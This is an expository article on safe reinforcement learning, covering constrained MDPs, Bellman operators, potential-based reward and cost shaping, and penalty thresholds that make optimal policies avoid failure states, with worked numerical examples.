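# Cost shaping and reward shaping for safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

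## Constraints, Bellman operators and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much numerical reward as possible. Designers usually want something besides reward. For example, a warehouse robot should move boxes quickly without wrecking its own arm or running into people. Reward shaping and cost shaping change the numbers from which the agent learns. When designers use them for safety, they look for a changed problem, called the shaped problem, whose best solution also obeys the safety constraint of the original one. Whether they succeed depends on what "safe" means and on mathematics that nearly all the methods share.

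### The decision problem and its constraint

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and randomised otherwise.

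The value function of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from each starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward from the starting state.

A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the constraint cost d(s), which counts unsafe events, and a budget d0. The agent now has to

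maximise E[ total reward ] subject to E[ total constraint cost ] ≤ d0.

A policy that meets the inequality is feasible. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses this form without discounting and adds up the costs until the episode reaches a terminal state. The form remains the common choice. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the standard formulation before extending it. Part of its appeal is that, with separate reward and cost signals, the designer only has to decide how many accidents are tolerable, not how much reward an accident is worth. The constraint also has the same mathematical shape as the reward total, so the same tools work on both.

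### Three meanings of "safe"

A budget on the expected total constraint cost limits the average across runs but not the cost of any single run. With a budget of 0.2, a policy that incurs no constraint cost in 98% of runs and a cost of 10 in the other 2% is feasible, because its expected cost is 0.2. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) stresses that a constraint on expected cost is weaker than a hard limit at every step, and that many algorithms for constrained MDPs control the expected cost without keeping each trajectory inside a safe region.

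A stricter version of the constraint requires the total constraint cost to stay at or below the budget d0 with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) addresses this version, the "almost surely constrained" MDP. The policy with the rare cost of 10 does not meet this stricter requirement.

The remaining interpretation of a constraint applies to states instead of totals. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. The agent has to stay in the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid failure forever. Forbidding only the failure states is not enough, because a car that has not yet hit a wall may already be too close to stop.

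These readings are equivalent when the budget is zero, but they can differ when the designer tolerates some cost. If d is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the total cost is never negative, so an average of zero means that the total is zero on every run, except for events of probability zero. Requiring the agent never to enter a failure state is therefore the zero-budget case of a constrained MDP.

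Engineers often have another requirement, a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show how it relates to a budget in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of at least one unsafe visit is never larger than the expected number of unsafe visits, so a budget of 0.02 expected visits guarantees a probability of at most 2%. The converse fails, because a policy that makes ten unsafe visits in 2% of runs, and none otherwise, meets the 2% cap but has 0.2 expected visits, ten times the budget. A designer who uses the budget in place of the cap will therefore still meet the cap, but may rule out good policies. Mestres and colleagues also treat the two as different constraints.

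Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety only after convergence or during training as well. This distinction is easy to overlook in a theorem about optimal policies. Proving that the final policy is feasible does not guarantee safety during the thousands of runs the agent needs to find it. Stricter safety requirements also usually reduce reward, so no single interpretation of the constraint suits every application.

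### Bellman operators and their fixed points

Most proofs about shaped problems are proofs about value functions, and their main tool is the Bellman operator. It takes a guess V of the value of each state and returns a new guess:

(T^π V)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The Bellman operator for a policy π takes the reward from acting for one step according to π, adds the guessed value of the state reached, and averages over the actions π might choose. The Bellman optimality operator T takes the maximum over actions instead of this average. If the constraint cost replaces the reward r, the operator for π evaluates how much constraint cost the policy will incur. Chow and colleagues use the operator for both reward and constraint cost.

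In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves the two properties that the other results depend on. The first is that the operator is monotone. If one guess is at least as high as another in every state, it remains so after the update, because probabilities are never negative. The operator is also a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most Δ in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most Δ, and discounting reduces this to γΔ. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this bound, since two lists whose corresponding entries differ by at most γΔ have maxima that differ by at most γΔ.

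The Banach fixed-point theorem, which Stefan Banach stated in 1922, guarantees that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point and that applying the contraction repeatedly leads to it from any starting guess. "Complete" means roughly that the space has no holes where a limit ought to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates why the space must be complete with the interval from 0 (excluded) to 1. Halving a number is a contraction on this interval, but repeated halving approaches 0, which is not in the interval, so there is no fixed point. Value functions on finitely many states are lists of real numbers, and the space of such lists is complete.

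One state is enough to watch this happen. Let the agent stay in that state for ever, earning a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.9. The operator is TV = 1 + 0.9V. Starting from 0, repeated application produces

0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439, 4.0951, …

and after 50 updates the estimate is about 9.95. The fixed point solves V = 1 + 0.9V, so it is 10. Starting from 20 instead produces 20, 19, 18.1, 17.29 and so on, down towards the same 10. The gap between the two sequences starts at 20 and shrinks to 18, then 16.2, losing a tenth each time.

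The example also shows how to bound an estimate's error. For discounted problems, the error is at most the size of the next update divided by 1 − γ. Hansen (2012) derives this bound as a special case of a more general one in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. At V = 9, the update moves the estimate to 9.1, a change of 0.1. Dividing that by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives a bound of 1, which here is exactly the distance to the true value.

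Monotonicity and contraction together give a way to verify upper bounds on the true value, which is more useful for safety. If the guess is 12 and one update lowers it to 11.8, then by monotonicity no later update can raise it, and by contraction the sequence converges to the true value, so 12 is an upper bound on that value. The same argument shows that, with any number of states, V is an upper bound on the true value function if an update does not raise V at any state. Applied to the constraint cost, this lets a designer certify that a policy stays within budget by checking one step at each state, without computing the policy's long-run cost. Lyapunov functions, as Chow and colleagues use the term, are functions V of this kind.

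Grand-Clément also uses the fixed point of T to prove what he calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs. An agent is optimal from every starting state if, in each state, it picks an action with the highest sum of one-step reward and the discounted value of the next state. Since an average never exceeds the largest number in it, the agent cannot do better by randomizing between actions. A finite, discounted MDP without constraints therefore has a deterministic optimal policy.

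### When episodes end

Designers often drop the discount for tasks that have a natural end. Setting γ = 1 in the one-state example gives TV = 1 + V, which has no fixed point because the agent collects 1 at every step forever and the total grows without limit. In a task that does end, the chance that the episode is still running takes the place of the discount in shrinking the gaps between value estimates.

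Hansen sets out the standard theory, due to Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every state. If all policies are proper, there is some m for which the episode ends within m steps with probability at least ρ > 0, whatever the agent does. Applying the operator m times then multiplies any gap by at most 1 − ρ, so Banach's theorem applies to the m-fold operator. Discounting is the special case in which every step has a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode. If an agent earns 1 per step and the episode ends with probability 0.1 after each step, then on average the episode lasts ten steps and the agent earns 10, as in the discounted example.

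A single application of the operator can also be a contraction if the distance between guesses weights the states differently. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) relies on this fact. When all policies are proper, one application of the undiscounted operator may not shrink the largest gap between two guesses, but it does shrink the largest gap under suitable state weights.

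Without the condition on all policies, the Bellman operator may not be a contraction. Hansen repeats a counterexample from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis with one non-terminal state, in which the agent can leave at a cost of 2 or stay for another step at a cost of 1. Minimising cost gives TJ = min(2, 1 + J). For any two guesses below 1, the update adds 1 to both, so the difference between them does not shrink. Iteration still finds the right answer in this case (0, 1, 2, 2, …). Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved convergence more generally, if at least one policy is proper and every improper one has infinite cost from some state, but their result does not guarantee a rate. Chow and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an upper bound on episode length, which is reasonable where the software imposes a time-out anyway.

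The undiscounted total has an advantage for safety because it counts late accidents in full. With γ = 0.9, an accident of cost 1 at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to a discounted total, so a discounted budget does little to prevent late accidents.

### The shortcut example

The shortcut example is about as small as a constrained MDP can be while still posing difficulties. The agent begins in a state called start, where it has two actions. "Slow" ends the episode with reward 0. "Shortcut" earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state called hazard, which has a constraint cost of 1, and then the episode ends. There is no discounting, and the budget d0 is 0.2.

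Without the budget, the value of hazard is 0, since no reward follows, and the value of start is max(0, 1 + 0) = 1, so the optimal policy always takes the shortcut. Every episode ends within two steps, so two applications of the Bellman operator reach these values from any initial guess. One application may not shrink the largest error, because an error in the guess for hazard passes to start at full size. If the error at start is divided by 2 and the error at hazard is left unchanged, each application at least halves the largest weighted error.

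A policy in this example is a single number, the probability p of taking the shortcut. The expected reward and the expected constraint cost both equal p. With the budget back in place, the constraint is p ≤ 0.2, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and an expected reward of 0.2. This policy uses the whole budget, so the constraint is binding.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected constraint cost | Within 0.2 on average | Within 0.2 on every run | Never enters hazard |
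|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Shortcut one time in five (p = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| Always shortcut (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |

The best policy depends on what "safe" means. A single run has a cost of either 0 or 1, so with a budget of 0.2 on every run the agent can never take the shortcut, and the best return it can get is 0. Treating hazard as a failure state gives the same result. The two definitions differ if the budget rises to 1, because every run is then within budget even if the agent always takes the shortcut, while a ban on entering hazard still rules it out.

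In the middle row, the optimal policy has to randomise. Of the two deterministic policies, always choosing slow earns nothing and always choosing the shortcut exceeds the budget.

The reason is geometric. Each policy gives an expected count of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Grand-Clément shows, for the discounted case, that the expected total reward is a linear function of these counts, that the attainable counts form a polytope (a flat-sided solid in many dimensions), and that its corners belong to deterministic policies. A linear function over a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. The budget adds a linear inequality that cuts the polytope and creates new corners, which belong to randomised policies. In the shortcut example, the polytope is the line segment from p = 0 to p = 1, and the budget cuts it at p = 0.2.

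Little randomisation is needed. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* establishes a similar limit for long-run averages, where K constraints require randomisation in at most K states.

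Even a single random choice can be hard to justify to a patient. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that people in medical decision-making often prefer a deterministic policy even when it is worse. The reward lost by requiring a deterministic policy depends on the problem. In the shortcut example all of it is lost, because the best feasible deterministic policy earns 0.

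The need to randomise also limits what shaping can do. A method that only rewrites the reward and drops the constraint leaves an unconstrained MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Whatever the new rewards are, always slow or always shortcut will be optimal. The policy with p = 0.2 can at most tie, and an algorithm that looks only for an optimum need not return it.

Some safety arguments also need a measure of how far apart two policies are, usually the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities in a given state. If one policy takes slow and shortcut with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.8 and 0.2, each action's probability differs by 0.1, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. With two actions, the distance equals the difference in the probability of either one. It is 0 for identical policies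 and 1 for policies that have no action in common, such as always slow and always shortcut.

The same questions apply to any shaping method meant to enforce a constraint. Does it change the reward, the constraint cost, the state description, or the available actions? What kind of safety does it provide, and does that safety hold during training or only after convergence? Does an optimal policy of the original constrained problem remain optimal in the shaped one? What must the designer know beforehand? This can range from a bound on the rewards to the full transition probabilities or a policy already known to be safe.

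## Potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Designers originally added extra rewards to speed up learning, not to make it safer. If the only reward is for reaching a distant goal, an agent can wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds a smaller reward for progress. The agent may then pursue the smaller reward instead of the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal kept circling to collect its reward for progress.

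Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state, and for every move from s to s′ adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Their theorem is that the shaped problem has the same optimal policies as the original one. Moving to a state of higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent that bonus. With γ = 1, a path that returns to its starting state earns exactly nothing extra, so circling no longer pays.

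### Two proofs

The shorter proof adds up the extra rewards along a run s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each intermediate state enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the sum telescopes and only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the term for the last state vanishes, every run from s₀ receives the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀). The value of every policy therefore shifts by the same constant. The suboptimal policies also keep their order and the differences in value between them, which is more than the theorem requires.

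The other proof uses the fixed point of the Bellman operator. Let T be the optimality operator of the original problem and T′ that of the shaped problem. Applying T′ to V − Φ gives

(T′(V − Φ))(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γE Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γE( V(s′) − Φ(s′) ) ] = (TV)(s) − Φ(s),

since the potentials of the next states cancel. If V* is the fixed point of T, then V* − Φ is a fixed point of T′, and a contraction has only one. In each state, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action by the same Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

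Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same corrections as an agent without them whose estimates start out higher by Φ(s). Bahrpeyma points out that the equivalence holds when the estimates are stored in a table, and that the two agents behave identically only if their choices depend on the differences between action values within a state. Under those conditions, the potential serves as an initial guess at the values, and a good guess speeds up learning.

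### Terminal states and bounded potentials

Both proofs assume that the agent's choices do not affect what the end of the run adds to the total shaping reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where they do. From a state of potential 0, an agent can move to a terminal state with reward 0 and potential 1000, or to another with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the terminal state with reward 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

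Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero in whichever state ends the run solves the problem, including when the run ends because time is up. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Removing the shaping reward from the final step does not solve the problem, because the same difference in potential could occur between the states just before the end.

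Discounted tasks that never end need a bounded potential, so that γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, with γ = 0.5 and Φ(n) = 2ⁿ. An agent that moves up one state per step receives a shaping reward of 0.5 × 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2ⁿ = 0 each time. An agent that stays in state 0 receives −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −1, so the potential favours climbing. With finitely many states, this can happen only if the designer assigns some state an infinite potential.

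### Whether other changes also preserve the optimum

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which people often overstate. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change to the rewards that lacks the potential form may lead to suboptimal policies, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

A designer who knows nothing about the rewards and transitions can safely use only potentials, but one who knows them can also use some other bonuses. In the shortcut example, suppose the designer adds 0.5 to the reward for slow and nothing to the shortcut. No potential can do this, since a potential adds the same total to both routes. The optimal policy stays the same because the shortcut's total reward is 1, while slow's is only 0.5 even with the bonus. If the shortcut's reward were 0.4, the same bonus would make slow optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation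 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

### Why a potential cannot make an unsafe optimum safe

A designer might try to discourage the shortcut by giving hazard a potential of −5 and the other states 0. Taking the shortcut then earns 1 − 5 = −4, but leaving hazard earns 0 − (−5) = 5. The total is still 1, so always taking the shortcut is still optimal. No other potential changes this, because the agent always regains on leaving hazard what it lost on entering. To change the optimum, the designer has to impose a penalty that the agent never gets back.

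Potential-based shaping can help with safety by speeding up learning when the problem already includes the constraint, either as a budget or as a large enough penalty. For instance, shaping the reward of a constrained MDP leaves the best feasible policy unchanged, because it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount. In the shortcut example, each policy's expected reward becomes p − Φ(start) while its expected constraint cost remains p, so the best feasible policy still has p = 0.2, even though that policy is not optimal without the budget.

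### Shaping the constraint cost

The constraint cost is also a sum along the run, so the designer can shape it in the same way:

d′(s, s′) = d(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the constraint (1 if there is none). With zero potential at the end of each run, every policy's expected total cost falls by Φ(s₀). If the designer also lowers the budget from d0 to d0 − Φ(s₀), exactly the same policies are feasible as before, and the same feasible policy earns the most reward. When the starting state is random, the shift is the average potential of the starting states. The sum telescopes in every single run, so with a fixed starting state a budget that must hold on every run survives the same shift.

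Shaping the cost without adjusting the budget can be dangerous. If the potential is 0.3 at the start and 0 elsewhere, and the budget stays at 0.2, the constraint becomes p − 0.3 ≤ 0.2, where p is the probability of taking the shortcut. The agent may then take the shortcut up to half the time instead of at most one time in five.

A more useful choice is a potential of 1 at hazard and 0 elsewhere, for which the budget stays at 0.2:

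| Move | Original cost | Change in potential | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, from start to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, from start to hazard | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| From hazard to the end | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent now incurs the cost on entering hazard instead of while it is there, and the total is the same. Starting from an estimate of zero, the Bellman operator now finds the expected cost p at start in one update. It previously needed two, because it had to correct the estimate for hazard first. When an accident happens hundreds of steps after the mistake that caused it, shaping could save many more updates, provided the designer can guess which states lead to accidents.

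A potential of 3 at hazard also leaves the total unchanged, but the agent incurs a cost of 3 on entering and a cost of −2 on leaving. Negative costs undermine several arguments that assume costs are nonnegative. An expected total of zero no longer implies a total of zero on every run, because negative totals on some runs can offset positive totals on others. The running total can also exceed the budget and then fall back within it. If the budget is 1 on every run, this run ends within budget, but a method that forbids the running total from ever exceeding 1 would reject it. Methods that track the remaining budget depend on it never increasing.

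Shaped costs stay non-negative if d(s) + γΦ(s′) ≥ Φ(s) for every possible move from s to s′. A Lyapunov function satisfies the opposite inequality on average, so using one as the potential makes the expected shaped cost of each step zero or negative.

### Dense costs from constraint automata

A good potential for the constraint cost should be high where a violation is near. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, obtained one from a finite automaton, which reads events one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. One of their constraints forbids an agent from dithering (moving left, right, left, right). The automaton tracks how much of this pattern has occurred and reaches an accepting state when the pattern is complete. A cost that is non-zero only in that state gives the agent no warning, so they added β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)), where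 q and q′ are successive automaton states and β sets the strength.

Their potential is (1/2)^(T/b), where T is the expected number of steps to a violation and b is the episode length divided by the number of violations allowed. For a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 25 violations, b is 40 steps. A state 40 steps from a violation has potential 1/2, a state 80 steps away has 1/4, and a violation itself has 1. They estimated the expected times from the agent's runs and updated the estimates only between episodes.

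The dense cost brought only a small benefit. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, it produced more reward for a given constraint cost only when the penalty on violations was small, which is where agents were least safe. Giving the agent the automaton's state as an extra input helped at every penalty level. Quint and colleagues also tested eight pairs of Atari games and constraints. In three of them, the setting with the fewest violations used the dense cost, but in one of those three the unconstrained agent had no violations either.

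More recent experiments show that the choice of potential can matter a great deal. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested two potentials with *RECREG*, which trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of a violation and takes over when an action looks too risky. The test environment was a 15-by-15 grid in which a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. The agent earns 1 for each coloured state it reaches in 250 steps, and if it enters a state marked B it must stay there for one more step. For scale, in the main results on this task RECREG averaged 22.0 per episode with a safety probability of 0.978. QL-λ, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the constraint cost from the reward, averaged 22.7 with a safety probability of 0.949.

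The "automated" potential comes from solving a small decision problem on the automaton alone, which gives higher values to automaton states closer to a violation. The "cycle-based" potential counts the steps on the shortest path from each automaton state back to the initial one. Each potential is added to the constraint cost as γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

The automated potential made RECREG's learning somewhat less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The result was worse with QL-λ, where the agent behaved as safely as possible but earned no reward. The cycle-based potential made RECREG's learning more stable and improved both safety and reward for QL-λ. Goodall and Belardinelli report these comparisons only as learning curves, for one environment. They also give the constraint's automaton 22 states in the account of the experiment but 4 in the list of environments.

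The success of the cycle-based potential is weak evidence for potential-based shaping. The theorem requires a bounded potential, but this one is infinite at a violation because no path leads back from there. An agent that commits a violation therefore receives an infinite penalty, or a very large one if the software substitutes a finite number, and later shaping terms never offset it. Part of the improvement may come from this heavier penalty.

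The automated potential may have failed for a different reason in each algorithm. RECREG's backup policy does not discount costs before a violation, but the printed shaping formula discounts the next potential, so the shaping terms do not cancel. With γ = 0.99, each step spent in an automaton state of potential 1 would lower the recorded cost by 0.01, which rewards staying close to a violation. QL-λ uses ordinary discounting, so this mismatch cannot explain its collapse. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping in QL-λ amounts to starting with low value estimates near violations, and an agent that avoids those states may never collect the experience to correct the estimates.

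### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the extra reward at step k is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s). The same version of the potential then applies when the agent enters a state and when it leaves, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards still telescopes.

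Many algorithms store past moves and learn from them again later, which makes it easy to mix old and new versions of the potential. Suppose the potential of a hazard is 1 when the agent enters it, but the software uses a new value of 3 when the agent leaves. The shaped costs are 1 and 1 − 3 = −2, so a run with an accident has a recorded cost of −1. Bahrpeyma explains that recalculating both potentials of a stored move with the current version avoids this mismatch. But the shaped problem then changes whenever the potential does, and the theorem does not guarantee that learning converges.

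Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, prove convergence for one such scheme, in which the potential is η times the agent's current estimate of each state's value. They show that one update multiplies the gap between two estimates by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|, which is below 1 when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). By Banach's theorem, the updates then converge to a unique fixed point, which has the same best actions as the original problem. With γ = 0.99 the upper limit is about 0.005, but in their tests on 40 Atari games η worked best at about 2, where the proof neither guarantees convergence nor rules it out.

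### Shaping that depends on the action

Other methods preserve the optimal policy without shifting the value of every action in a state by the same amount, as potentials do. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from any extra reward, such as an exploration bonus, and corrects it only where it would make a suboptimal action look optimal or an optimal one look suboptimal. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, this method outperformed an uncorrected exploration bonus, while earlier methods that preserve the optimum did not. The guarantee holds for an ideal version that uses exact values, which a practical agent has to estimate.

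This extra freedom is unsuitable for a constraint cost, because a budget depends on the cost of every policy and not just on which one is best. Suppose a designer adds 0.5 to the cost of slow in the shortcut example. Always choosing slow is still the lowest-cost policy, but the expected cost is now 0.5 + 0.5p. Raising the budget by 0.5 to compensate would allow p = 0.4, twice the original limit.

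## A fixed penalty for reaching failure states

A penalty that the agent never gets back can change which policy is optimal. The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount p from the reward when the system enters a failure state and then ends the run. In the shortcut example, with hazard as the failure state, the shortcut is worth 1 − p while slow is still worth 0. The agent still takes the shortcut when p = 0.5. The two actions tie when p = 1, and for any larger p the only optimal policy is to always choose slow.

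Engineers have long chosen such penalties by trial and error. Massiani and colleagues proved that if failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and any larger penalty does too.

### Doomed states and the penalised problem

The theorem applies to deterministic systems, in which an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. After a failure, the system stays in a sink state forever and receives no reward. From any state outside the viability kernel, every policy fails after finitely many steps.

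A policy is safe if it never leaves the kernel when it starts there. Let V(s) be the highest return that a safe policy can achieve from state s. The penalised problem drops the restriction to safe policies and maximises

total discounted reward − p γᵗ,

where t is the step at which the system fails. The second term is zero if it never fails. The optimal value of this problem is V_p(s).

Massiani and colleagues call V_p a safe value function if every policy that attains it is safe and optimal among the safe policies. The definition covers every such policy because a learning algorithm returns one optimal policy and the designer does not choose which. In the shortcut example with p = 1, always going slow and always taking the shortcut are both optimal.

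Safe policies never incur the penalty, so raising p lowers only the returns of policies that fail. Once p is so large that no failing policy is optimal, the solutions of the penalised problem are exactly the best safe policies, and V_p equals V at every state in the kernel. Raising p further changes only the values of doomed states. Dolgopolik (2019), in *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II*, calls such a penalty exact, meaning that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions beyond some finite penalty strength.

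Inside the kernel, the constrained problem is an ordinary MDP in which the agent may choose only actions that stay in the kernel. It therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, which an unconstrained problem can reproduce. With a positive budget, the best policy may have to randomise, and Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample in which no fixed penalty has the same effect as the constraint.

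### Leaving must be worth less than staying

A proof should compare the penalty with the gain from leaving the kernel at the moment the agent leaves, because delaying the exit discounts both by the same factor. It can't rely on every failing policy losing some minimum amount to the penalty. If an agent stays in the kernel for 100 steps before leaving and γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks the penalty to less than 0.003% of p.

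Let r_leave be the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and r_stay the lowest reward for any action that does. The condition is

r_leave + γ · (highest V_p of any doomed state) < r_stay + γ · (lowest V of any state in the kernel).

Massiani and colleagues call this the zeroth-order condition, because it compares values directly and does not involve their slopes.

To see why the condition makes every optimal policy safe, suppose a policy starts in the kernel and eventually fails, and let T be the last step at which it is still in the kernel. A second policy copies the first until step T, then takes an action that stays in the kernel and follows a best safe policy afterward. The two earn the same rewards before step T. From step T on, the first earns at most the left side of the condition and the second at least the right side, both discounted by γᵀ. The second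 policy earns strictly more, so the first was not optimal. The second policy may act differently on two visits to the same state, but the MDP on the kernel has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and is at least as good.

The condition is stronger than safety requires, because it compares the best doomed state with the worst safe one even when no action leads from the neighbourhood of one to the other.

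### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that from any doomed state the system fails within N steps, whatever the agent does. If the first state outside the kernel is always a failure state, N is 0. Let R be the highest reward available in a doomed state, or 0 if all of those rewards are negative. The agent then collects at most N + 1 rewards before the run is over, which are worth at most

R (1 + γ + … + γᴺ) = R (1 − γᴺ⁺¹) / (1 − γ).

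The penalty arrives at step N at the latest, so it costs at least pγᴺ. In every doomed state, therefore,

V_p ≤ R (1 − γᴺ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) − pγᴺ.

As p grows, this bound falls without limit. The right side of the zeroth-order condition does not contain p at all. Some finite p therefore makes the condition true, and a larger p only widens the gap. Solving for p gives the threshold

p* = [ R (1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᴺ,

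where V_min is the lowest V in the kernel. Every penalty above p* is sufficient.

The shortcut example has no discount, so the first fraction becomes N + 1. The agent reaches hazard directly from start, so N = 0. Hazard gives no reward, r_leave is 1, and r_stay and V_min are both 0. The formula gives p* = 1, which is exactly where the agent stops taking the shortcut.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and V_min = 0. If failure takes at most 5 steps, the agent can collect at most 4.69 in discounted reward in doomed states. The difference in reward on the step into those states adds 1/0.9, or 1.11, so the penalty has to outweigh a total of 5.80. Discounting over five steps reduces the penalty to 59% of its size, so p* = 5.80/0.59, or about 9.8. If failure can take 20 steps, the total rises to 10.0, but discounting leaves only 12% of the penalty, and p* is about 82.

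| Longest time to failure | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 steps | 127 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 steps | 4.2 million | 82 | 24 |
| 50 steps | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,147 | 68 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps between the mistake and the failure, because each step discounts the penalty once more, while the rewards for leaving come early. With γ = 0.5, a penalty 20 steps away is scaled down to about one millionth of its size, so only an enormous penalty deters the agent.

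These figures assume that a failure ends the run. If the agent can keep earning rewards afterwards, as in a simulator that puts a crashed car back on the road, the penalty must also outweigh those rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1 per step forever, the threshold rises from 9.8 to 18.8 for N = 5, and from 82 to 91 for N = 20.

### Rewards and horizons that raise the threshold

The table might suggest making the agent as far-sighted as possible, but this can backfire. Massiani and colleagues work out a continuous-time example of a robot on a shelf. The robot pays 1 per unit of time on the shelf unless it is parked at the far end, and earns 1 per unit of time while falling. When it hits the ground it breaks. If T_f is the duration of the fall, L/v the time it takes to cross the shelf, and τ the time over which the weight on future rewards falls by a factor of e, the smallest sufficient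 penalty is

p* = τ (2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

If the fall takes 1 time unit and the crossing takes 5, the penalty must exceed about 59 for τ = 0.2 and 4.3 for τ = 2. This threshold then rises to 5.0 for τ = 5 and approaches 6 as τ grows, because a very far-sighted robot counts the full cost of driving to the far end (5 units) plus the 1 unit it would earn by falling.

The reward function often affects the penalty needed more than the discount factor does. In a second example, with γ = 0.6, a simplified satellite must avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for resting at the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough, because the satellite can reach the target from everywhere in the kernel and from nowhere outside it. Massiani and colleagues needed a penalty of 111 when the satellite was instead rewarded for being near the right altitude at any speed,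 because it then also earned rewards in some states where it was moving too fast to avoid failure. A reward function that discourages high speed and thruster use required 136, because it makes some safe states unattractive. Adding rewards inside the kernel or costs outside it never raises the penalty needed, and a designer who knows only roughly where the kernel lies can still apply this.

With no task reward, any positive penalty yields a safe value function that is zero in the kernel and negative outside it, so an agent that learns this function has also computed the kernel. The difference in value can be small, though. In the first satellite example, with a penalty of 1, the threshold that separates the two sets has to lie between −0.0054 and 0, because at γ = 0.6 the penalty for a failure several steps away is discounted to almost nothing.

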